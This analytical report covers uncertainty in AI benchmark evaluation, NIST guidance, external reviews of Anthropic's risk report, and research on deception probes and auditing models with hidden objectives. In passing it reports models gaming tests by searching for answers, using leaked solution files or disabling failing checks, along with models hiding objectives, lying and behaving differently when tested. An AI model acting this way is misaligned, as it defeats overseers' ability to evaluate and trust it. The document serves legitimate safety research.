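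The uncertainties differ because chance enters in two places. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. For benchmark accuracy, that is the only source of random scatter. Generalised accuracy also depends on which questions happened to end up in the test. With n questions and K attempts at each, the standard formulas are roughly

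variance for benchmark accuracy = W / (nK)

variance for generalised accuracy = (B + W/K) / n

Let p be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. W is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, which is large if the model often gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. B is the variance of p across questions. More attempts per question reduce W's contribution but not B's.

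For example, a model might always get 60 of the 100 questions right, always get 20 wrong, and get the other 20 right half the time. Its accuracy is 70 per cent, W is 0.05 and B is 0.16. Taking twice the standard uncertainty, as in the coffee example, gives these intervals:

| | One attempt per question | Ten attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 70 ± 4.5 per cent | 70 ± 1.4 per cent |
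| Generalised accuracy | 70 ± 9.2 per cent | 70 ± 8.1 per cent |

Ten attempts measure the model's performance on these 100 questions precisely, but provide little more information about how it would do on similar questions. A rival that scores 75 per cent after ten attempts may be clearly better on the benchmark but not clearly better in general. NIST's summary of the report notes that some pairs of real models can differ in this way.

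Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of n. In the example this gives ± 9.2, which is right for generalised accuracy with one attempt per question but about twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy. An interval that is too wide can hide a real difference between two models, or between the same model before and after a safety fix.

### The model NIST proposes

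Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other fields and rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each answer depends on the ability of the language model, a, and the ease of the question, d:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + d

The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever values a and d take. With a = 1, the model has a 73 per cent chance of answering an average question (d = 0) correctly and a 27 per cent chance on a hard one (d = −2). The name includes "mixed" because each language model has its own fixed a, while d is drawn at random from a distribution, typically a bell curve, whose width the software estimates from the answers. To get generalised accuracy, the evaluator averages p over the whole distribution, which includes questions that nobody has written.

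Keller and colleagues tried this on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM and the simpler methods gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy. The intervals were widest for the simple average, narrower when the evaluators used repeated attempts, and narrowest for the GLMM.

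The GLMM's extra precision comes from its assumptions. If question difficulty doesn't follow the assumed curve, the interval may be too narrow. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. NIST limits its claim for the method to models that are "well specified".

Evaluators can also use the GLMM to identify the sources of variation in scores. A set of language models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the argument task, more of the variation came from changing answers to the same question. An evaluator who wants a more precise estimate for the table task therefore needs more questions, while repeated attempts would help more with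 the argument task. Users can also work around failures more easily when they recur on the same questions.

One finding casts some doubt on GPQA-Diamond. The difficulty labels its question writers assigned were only weakly related to the difficulty the GLMM estimated. The questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, but the labels could also be wrong for people. The same concern applies to probes trained on expert-written labels.

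A framework from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, by Bilson, Cox and colleagues, deals with the uncertainty of a single classification, whereas AI 800-3 deals with the uncertainty of an average over many answers. A regulator would need the first kind of estimate to judge whether the car dealer's assistant deceived one particular customer, and something like the second to judge how often it deceives customers. NIST's distinction also applies to a probe, since an AUROC can describe either a fixed set of labelled replies or all replies of that kind, though an uncertainty budget for a probe would need further entries.

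### Rules for running a test

Statistical analysis can't make up for a badly run test. NIST's guidance on running tests is AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked for comments on an initial draft by 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The news list of NIST's AI centre showed no final version in early December, so AI 800-2 is still a draft.

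According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft draws on an established NIST framework for expressing measurement uncertainty. It also warns that factors such as prompt format can shift results in ways the statistical analysis doesn't capture.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has built on the draft. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and its members are the EU and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it published a list of points its members agreed on, which NIST announced in February 2026. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) followed in July with fuller guidance.

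Under the guidance, an evaluator first states the purpose of the test and its "measurement construct", the ability it should measure, and explains why the tasks should reflect that ability. The evaluator then divides the questions into three sets with no overlap: as a rule of thumb, two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result. Tuning on the questions used for the final score tends to inflate it, and the Network counts this among the most common and most consequential mistakes. If a second language model marks the answers, people should check a representative sample of its marks.

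The Network also asks for error bars and full logs, including the model version, the settings and the company that runs the model. The company matters because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one has compressed the weights to save money. Answers can also vary with how a company's computers group incoming requests, even at a setting that should remove randomness. A second laboratory repeating a test may therefore be testing a slightly different system.

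None of this binds developers in the EU, but guidance the EU helped write is probably among the closest things to the "standardised protocols" mentioned in the AI Act.

Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for building tests suited to their own uses. But two organisations that each build their own test will have trouble comparing results.

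### Errors that an interval leaves out

The intervals in AI 800-3 account for randomness in the model's answers and in the selection of questions. They do not widen if the benchmark measures the wrong thing or the model has seen the answers.

Measuring the wrong thing is a failure of construct validity. A developer could test the dealer's assistant with multiple-choice questions on honest selling, and the assistant might answer them all correctly but still deny the accident to a customer. The score would be a good measure only of what the model knows about honesty. The Network warns that marking automatically pushes evaluators towards things a machine can easily mark, which don't include honest conduct over a long conversation.

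A model may also have trained on the benchmark's questions, which researchers call contamination, and so score higher than it would on unseen ones. Some models raise their scores during the test by searching the web for answers, finding a solution file left in the test environment, or disabling the checks they were failing. The Network describes these problems and some remedies, but doesn't say how common the problems are.

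To address contamination, NIST holds the test data itself. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes the programme, AITE, which opened in July 2026. Organisations supply suitable data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the models on data the developers have not seen and publishes the results. Every model faces the same items under the same metrics. The first three tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None includes secret test cases for deception, which would help check both behavioural tests and probes.

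The Princeton researchers also measured reliability, another omission from current evaluations. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and calculated twelve measures of reliability, such as whether an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) gets the same result twice. The same agent frequently succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. Accuracy rose steadily between models released in early 2024 and those released in late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Princeton University calls the findings preliminary, and they rest on a small number of benchmarks and on models that newer ones have replaced. Still, they suggest that a single run is weak evidence and that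 a regulator shouldn't infer reliability from a high average score.

The same study used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks in which some of the official answers were wrong. Agents that had solved such a task and were rightly confident about it therefore looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the known errors, nearly every model's scores for predicting its own failures improved.

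Anyone who rereads the questions can find a fault in the answer key, but rereading them won't show whether a model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it. Evaluators may notice when a model writes that it is probably being tested, and the Network wants them to report this. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, and the Network says that measuring this unspoken awareness is a matter for research. An internal metric could help behavioural testing here if a probe could show that the model's activations differ between tests and real use.

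### Monitoring after release, and the model's internals

Since a model may behave differently in tests, evaluators also want to monitor it in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the difficulties of doing so from 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, from checking whether a system still works as intended to tracking its effects on society.

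Many of the difficulties they found concern measurement. Practitioners lack trusted standards for what to monitor and how. After a system is released, there is often no correct answer to compare its output with, or the answer comes late and costs too much to obtain. One workshop participant described the recording of uncertainty as "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Much of the behavioural monitoring that internal metrics would join also has no stated uncertainty, so this immaturity is not unique to internal metrics.

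Rao and colleagues list only one barrier specifically under security monitoring, which is deceptive behaviour. A system that detects it is being observed may give a misleading picture of itself. NIST's announcement of their report describes methods for detecting such behaviour as underexplored. Rao and colleagues also identify a lack of direct visibility into models as a gap. They cite research on a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation needs access to model internals, and they extend that point to models already in use. They record what experts say is missing but do not propose a way to measure it.

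NIST's recent publications do not cover internal metrics. AI 800-3 analyses answers from models that the evaluators could use only through an online interface, without access to activations. AITE scores performance on tasks. The Network's guidance covers automatically marked responses and excludes adversarial testing and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Deception is largely a question of propensity, so the guidance leaves out even the behavioural tests that would be the most direct alternatives to a deception probe.

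CAISSI may have more reason to look inside models than these documents suggest. Its remit includes assessing whether AI systems from adversary countries contain backdoors or "other covert, malicious behavior". It has evaluated Chinese models with public weights, including GLM-5.2, and anyone with the weights can compute a probe score without asking the developer. CAISSI's predecessor also signed a research agreement with a non-profit that writes software for secure computation. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the aim as rigorous evaluation of models, data or benchmarks that must stay confidential. Such software might one day let an outsider run a probe without seeing the weights, although the announcement doesn't mention activations.

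### A safety claim examined from outside

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a developer's own case for safety, shows what regulators could expect from current methods. It makes an absence claim, stated as a probability: "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in Anthropic's models. This means Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that a model has seriously harmful aims across most situations without the company having noticed.

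Anthropic supports it with four further claims. Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with training processes designed to produce it suggest that it is somewhat unlikely, as does a look at how the company trained these models. The company's alignment assessment, which tests for bad behaviour and bad aims, also suggests that it is unlikely. Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only to the extent that they are independent. If a model could deceive the tests, and earlier models could have done so too, then the reasons based on earlier models and on the alignment assessment would fail together. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

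Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, and much less because the safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods, which have no known detection limit, would have detected a higher risk.

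The terms of the review also limit how much it can add. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, did not test the models, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither. The reviewers say that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions.

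Much greater access improved METR's second review, done in November, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its conclusions about the risk, but readers can't examine most of the evidence or reproduce the review.

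### Why a clean record can't show absence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, think that more access and effort would not be enough to solve the problem. They accept behavioural evidence for bounded claims, such as that a system's error rates for two groups differ by less than a set amount. But they don't accept it as evidence that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during the tests produces the same results as a model that never had one.

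Suppose an analyst draws 300 conversations at random from those the dealer's assistant will have with customers and finds no false denials. If the true rate of false denials were 1 per cent, the probability of finding none in 300 conversations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The analyst can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. This bounded claim holds as long as the customers and the assistant behave as they did in the sample.

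For a hidden objective, the analyst has to compare two explanations of the same record. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

odds after the tests = odds before × P(record | hidden objective) / P(record | none)

If the model hides its objective perfectly, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1. Someone who initially thought that one model in fifty has a hidden objective should keep that estimate even after a million clean tests.

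Perfect hiding is a strong assumption, however. If a model with a hidden objective gives itself away in a fraction s of tests, the tests are independent, and a model without one always passes, then n clean tests multiply the odds of a hidden objective by (1 − s)ⁿ. With s at one in a thousand, 3,000 clean tests cut the odds by a factor of about 20. With s at one in a million, they hardly change the odds. So behavioural tests can in principle provide evidence that a model has no hidden objective, but the strength of that evidence depends on s, which can't be determined from the clean results. Researchers can measure s in models they have trained to hide something, but a model that learned to hide on its own may be better at it.

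### Do governments demand such proof?

Seth and Sankarapu also try to show how widespread the problem is by examining 21 governance instruments, mostly laws, guidelines and codes from 13 jurisdictions. They compare the model access that each instrument's evidence requires with the access that outside evaluators usually get, and call the difference the audit gap. A green rating means that outsiders can verify the claims now, amber means that they could with better access arrangements, and red means that the access needed isn't in use on any scale.

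In their table, three instruments are red, sixteen are amber, one is partly green and one has no rating. The red ones are the AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems, California's frontier-model transparency law (SB-53) and an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed (SB-1047). The partly green one is Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, which they praise for mostly keeping to claims that behavioural tests can support.

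Seth and Sankarapu admit that the ratings are partly normative, because they depend on judging what evaluators ought to be able to obtain. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text and expect others to disagree on borderline cases. In an appendix they refer to four red instruments, apparently because they counted SB-1047 twice. More seriously, the ratings don't seem to follow the stated rule. In the table, SB-53 and Article 55 of the AI Act presuppose the same kinds of access (behavioural tests and documents), but SB-53 is rated red and Article 55 amber. They justify the red rating by saying that nobody can verify SB-53's claims with that access, which is the paper's own thesis. The table shows how two authors read these instruments and shouldn't count as independent support for their argument.

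The word "demands" in Seth and Sankarapu's title is also open to question. Article 55 does not require providers to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu reach the absence claim by asking what would have to be true for a company's risk assessment to be meaningful, and they concede that a developer can comply with SB-53 while the gap remains. Anthropic's risk report is perhaps a better example than any of the statutes, because in it a developer does make an absence claim.

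### The case for better tests and safety cases

Defenders of behavioural evidence reply that regulators in any field rarely get proof of absence. An aircraft manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is low enough for a given use, and the authority accepts a probability rather than proof. They argue that AI developers could do the same with better tests. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which these products operate. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a language model might come to hide an objective.

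The reply is stronger than they allow, because a safety case doesn't have to show that a model has no hidden objective. It can argue that a model with one would be too weak to do much damage, or that safeguards would stop it. METR agreed with Anthropic mainly on the first ground. But that argument will stop working as models improve, and the case will then have to rely on the safeguards or on knowing something about the model's aims. Seth and Sankarapu treat safeguards that work whatever the model's aims as a complement to internal evidence, which seems right. A regulator needs to know less about hidden objectives as a developer's evidence for such safeguards gets stronger.

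They say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or if internal evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing good models from deceptive ones. They propose a pilot to test this.

Under Bayes' rule, a probe score, like a test record, changes the odds that a model has a hidden objective only if models with one tend to score differently from models without one. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that standardised internal evidence could repeat the old problem with a "veneer of causal explanation". A developer might also train a model, on purpose or not, until the probe reads "honest" whatever the model is doing. Even with access to activations, we can't know whether a metric detects hidden objectives until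 someone tests it on models whose objectives are known by other means.

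## Defining the measured property and checking that the metric tracks it

Before anyone can test a deception probe on models with known objectives, they have to decide what the probe should measure. The measured property could be any of at least three things, and a high AUROC is compatible with more than one of them.

### Three candidates for the measurand

The probe's score is the easiest property to define. If the measured property is "the value of w · h + b at layer 40, averaged over the reply", the probe measures it by definition, just as a Rockwell test measures Rockwell hardness. Engineers can use Rockwell numbers because they know from long experience how steel of a given hardness wears. Nobody has that kind of experience with probe scores, so a regulator can't judge a reply's honesty from a score of 0.6.

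Another candidate is a representation of deception, meaning a pattern in the model's activations that carries information about whether someone is deceiving someone else. A model needs such a pattern to follow a crime novel or warn a customer about a scam. A probe that detected the pattern perfectly would therefore flag the scam warning, even though the model is deceiving nobody.

A regulator probably cares most about the model's disposition to deceive, which concerns what it would do. The dealer's assistant may answer honestly all day and still deny the accident once someone orders it to close the sale at any cost. One way to turn the disposition into a quantity is

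D = P(the reply is deceptive | the situation comes from S)

where S is a stated population of situations, such as all conversations in which a customer asks about a car's history. A value of D means little without S, and a low score on one reply doesn't rule out a high D. Finding a pattern is also different from finding what drives the behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports cases in which detecting deception in a model and controlling it came apart.

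"Deceptive" needs a definition too. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal, from a conditioned response. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false, but a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining opens doors. In one of their examples, which resembles the credit-scoring system, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to conceal its bias or just picked up a habit of wording, and the summaries alone are not enough to tell which.

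Many researchers measure lying instead, which is easier to define. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false in the context where it makes it. Role-play complicates even this narrower task. Suppose a model is told to play a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat. Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether a role-playing model is deceiving anyone. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, do count the statement as a lie, because it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant and exposes the reader to the same false content. A probe that does not flag the statement would be wrong under their definition but possibly right under another.

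### A definition for a second laboratory

For the dealer's probe, a definition that another laboratory could apply might look like this, assuming a model with 80 layers:

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights, their numerical precision and the software that runs them |
| Context | The dealer's full instructions, including the accident record, and the conversation up to the reply; no fictional persona |
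| Property | Whether the reply asserts something about the car that the model believes to be false |
| Labelling rule | Two people note what the reply claims. The laboratory then asks the model the same question five times, with the accident record but without the order to close the sale. Five answers that contradict the reply make it a lie, five that agree make it honest, and anything else is undetermined |
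| Layer | The residual stream after layer 40 |
| Token position | Every token of the visible reply, but none of the model's preceding reasoning; the score is the average |
| Threshold | The value that 1 per cent of a named set of honest replies exceed, counting each reply once |

The first four rows define the property, and the last three describe one way of measuring it. Another laboratory could use a different layer and still measure the same property, unless the property is defined as the score itself, in which case every row belongs to the definition. The choice of layer can change the result substantially. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a logistic-regression probe on multiple-choice answers that a model had falsified under pressure. The probe's AUROC was 0.64 a fifth of the way through the network and 0.31 two thirds of the way through.

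The definition covers only lies about the car. An assistant that answers "It drives beautifully" may well have misled the customer without saying anything false. A regulator who wants to cover omissions needs another labelling rule, and perhaps another probe.

The five repeated questions follow von Klinski and colleagues, who sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant to establish what it believes. This method assumes that the belief doesn't change with the instructions. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself, so its false answer may have been honest. The accident case is safer because both sets of instructions contain the record.

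Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in all such rules. Anyone who proves that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie, so test sets contain only lies that can be detected in some way. They partly address this by asking about the belief indirectly. They trained a model to assume that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When they asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form, "je suis allée". On such indirect tasks, their models acted on the trained belief in 60 or 78 per cent of cases, depending on the base model. For most of the seven families of existing test models they surveyed, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

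### Scale types and nominal properties

Each reply is classed as "lie", "honest" or "undetermined", so the property is nominal, as most safety properties are. A model either has a backdoor or doesn't, and fabrication, omission and exaggeration are kinds of lie with no natural order. Bilson and colleagues use psychologist S. S. Stevens's four scale types to show which statistics make sense for which property. The last column adds examples from AI evaluation.

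| Scale | Everyday example | Typical value | Spread | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Blood group | Mode (the commonest category) | No distances to work with | The verdict on a reply |
| Ordinal | Stage of cancer | Median | Interquartile range | A probe's score, at best |
| Interval | Calendar year | Mean | Standard deviation | The ability a in NIST's statistical model, if that model fits |
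| Ratio | Mass | Mean | Standard deviation | The share of deceptive replies, D |

Each scale also allows the typical values in the rows above it. An AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it is valid for an ordinal quantity. Averaging the scores of a reply's tokens is more doubtful, because it assumes that the step from 0.1 to 0.6 means as much as the step from 0.6 to 1.1. If the steps differ in meaning, ranking the replies by their median scores might give a different order, and the analyst would have no principled way to choose between the two rankings.

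Even the order of a metric's scores needs justification. Perrier draws on a theory in which numbers measure a property when relations between the numbers mirror relations between the things measured. For example, longer rods get larger numbers, and anyone can check which rod is longer by laying them side by side. There is no agreed way to check which of two replies is more deceptive without using a probe or a similar judgement, so it isn't clear what the order of the scores should mirror.

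The VIM and the GUM offer little help with verdicts because their writers had quantities in mind. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the mean, and verdicts have neither a mean nor distances. Bilson and colleagues identify one exception in the GUM series, a document on conformity assessment. It covers cases where a laboratory measures a quantity, such as the mercury in a water sample, and uses a fixed limit to turn the result into "conforming" or "non-conforming", with a probability attached. A probe with a threshold similarly turns a score into a verdict, but the analyst has fitted both the probe and the threshold to data, and the document doesn't cover the uncertainty this adds.

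If a classifier gives a probability p for each category, as Bilson and colleagues propose, an analyst can replace the standard deviation with the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

With two categories and logarithms to base 2, H is 0 when the verdict is certain and 1 when both categories are equally likely. A reply with a 70 per cent probability of being a lie has an entropy of 0.88, close to the value for two equally likely categories. The accuracy of these probabilities is limited by the quality of the labels and examples used to estimate them.

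### A deception probe and an auditing game

Much of the later work on deception probes starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues. For one probe, they gave a model true statements after instructing it to be either honest or dishonest, and fitted a logistic regression to the activations. For another, they used short role-plays in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. They then tested the probes in situations where nobody had told the model to lie. In one, the model plays a trading bot, acts on an insider tip and has to answer its boss's questions about the trade.

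According to Seth and Sankarapu's summary, the probes distinguished honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones.

When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the method, they could reproduce the detection rate only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The published method gives each honest reply one average score and sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of those replies exceed it. The code instead set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across replies. With the threshold set as published, detection on the role-play test fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The AUROCs don't depend on a threshold, so they are unaffected. Rebuilds also differ in which tokens they use for training. Cooney and colleagues used the last five tokens of shortened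 statements, while von Klinski and colleagues used all tokens except the last five.

The other prominent result from 2025 is the auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They gave a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these beliefs, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences, and the researchers trained it not to reveal this. Teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams identified the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to that data failed.

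Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for interpretability tools. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because their comparison team lacked access to the data as well as the activations. When a team finds the objective with access to both, its success doesn't show how much the activations contributed.

In a larger test that separates the tools better, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model, first by chatting with it and then with one extra tool at a time. A run succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which happened 35.5 per cent of the time with chat alone. The best tool, in which a second model wrote varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent without using the target's internals.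 Tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the easier models, but hardly helped with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations.

These figures measure how useful a tool is to one agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent could fail to use the right evidence even when a tool brought it up. So a poor result doesn't prove that an internal metric is invalid, but it weakens the case for relying on it when an easier outside test is available.

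### How probes cope with new kinds of lie

Probes from 2025 did well on the tests their developers chose. Cooney and colleagues ran four detectors on 31 models they had prompted to lie, then on models they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

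| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe after Goldowsky-Dill | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning as well as its reply, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favored this detector because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC on the trained lies was still 0.75, so its scores partly distinguished lies from other replies even though the threshold no longer worked.

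In a follow-up experiment, the researchers prompted a model to keep the user's gender secret instead of training it to. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still did no better than chance, so it seems to fail on this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or trained to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its earlier drop.

Von Klinski and colleagues studied what such probes detect instead of lies. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given as the ordinary assistant and half as characters such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated the true answers from the false ones well. But the false answers always followed instructions to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting those instructions. When the researchers placed the true and false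 answers after the same character instructions, the AUROC of one Goldowsky-Dill probe on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of the version trained on role-plays fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

They also built a test in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as the truthful one. The exception gave reversed results on some other tests. Because developers train models to be honest, models that lie in the training data are often also disobeying, and a probe trained on that data could learn to detect either lying or disobedience.

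The probe that Moustafa and colleagues tested varied even more. At the deeper layer, its AUROC was 0.84 when a model misrepresented whether it was a human or an AI, and 0.13 when a model denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A value below 0.5 means the probe systematically rated the denials as more honest than the truthful replies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of lie have opposite representations. The labels may also be wrong. A model that denies dangerous knowledge may be repeating a trained refusal without being aware that it is false, and the human-or-AI test resembles the setup in which Gemini seemed to believe it was Qwen. On a related set of multiple-choice answers, Cooney and colleagues found that an AI checker disputed the answer key for 34 per cent of the answers labelled as lies.

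Some results are more favourable. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe fitted to one family of models that detected deception in two others, and that kept working when the researchers changed the language or the way they elicited the lie. This transfer makes it less likely that the probe depends on a quirk of one model, but it doesn't rule out a confusion that many models share, such as the one between honesty and obedience. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found signs of both a common component and separate kinds of deception. Many probes easily detected several kinds, but a probe built for a particular kind ranked among the best three for that kind in only 8 of 16 cases. All four of Cooney and colleagues' detectors also detected prompted lies better when the model under test was more capable.

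A regulator could reasonably accept a probe for the kind of lie and the model it was tested on, but extending the result to other lies isn't yet justified. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as "with at least 95 per cent probability, this model does not believe it has goal G". They think it more plausible that detectors could serve as one auditing tool among several.

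### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a model's activations into features that people can label. Moustafa and colleagues fitted the same classifiers to SAE features and to raw activations, at one layer of one model, Gemma 2 27B, and the SAE gave no clear benefit. With logistic regression, the AUROCs on four kinds of lie were 0.67, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.35 for the raw activations, and 0.67, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.31 for the SAE features. The researchers didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

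That isn't very surprising, because the features are computed from h and so can't contain information about deception that h lacks, and the SAE may lose some of what h contains. An SAE can make a pattern easier to find when nobody has labelled examples. But Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which SAEs did worse on practical tasks than linear probes or, in one case, random baselines. Another study they cite extends the negative finding to automatically labelled deception features. SAEs also gave the investigating agent in AuditBench little benefit on any type of model. A feature labelled "deception" therefore needs at least as much checking as a probe.

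### Checks that separate a metric from a correlate

With 500 labelled replies and an activation of several thousand entries, a probe can almost always find some w that separates the two groups of training replies perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on new replies is therefore the minimum, and a control task goes further. The analyst replaces the real labels with an arbitrary rule, such as labelling replies about some car models "deceptive" and replies about others "honest", then refits the probe and tests it on new replies about the same cars. If the probe does as well as before, its accuracy may reflect how readily a probe can learn any rule. Much higher accuracy on the real labels rules this out.

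*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hewitt and Liang and others on how far a probe's accuracy shows that a concept is present in the activations. The paper's classifiers also use products of activation entries, which improved detection of some kinds of harmful prompt by up to 10 per cent over a linear probe. More flexible classifiers can learn more arbitrary rules, so control tasks matter more for them.

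For a random-model baseline, the analyst runs the same procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network's activations still depend on the words, so a probe might learn that replies containing "guarantee" are usually lies. If the probe does almost as well on the random network, its success comes from the wording, not from what the real model has learned. Lan and colleagues recommend such baselines, along with scrambled labels, and expect a sound method to do clearly worse on them.

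Neither baseline would expose the confusion between honesty and obedience, because a trained model does represent obedience. Exposing it requires a held-out distribution, meaning test data that differ from the training data in some systematic way, such as a new topic or a new reason for lying. Such a test rules out correlates that occur only in the training set, but the result can depend heavily on which difference is chosen. One probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested, fitted to the DolusChat data set, was almost unaffected when true and false answers shared the same character instructions (0.906 and 0.901), but scored 0.032 on the square-brackets test.

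The most informative test sets therefore reverse a particular correlation, so that the suspected correlate and the real property predict different results. Von Klinski and colleagues used the same idea to build a better probe, adding training examples in which the instructions require the wrong answer. The new probe scored 0.976 on the character test and 1.000 on the tests for known correlates. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the training data targeted some of those correlates. A probe that passes such tests may also still track other correlates. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three correlate tests but 0.171 on the character test.

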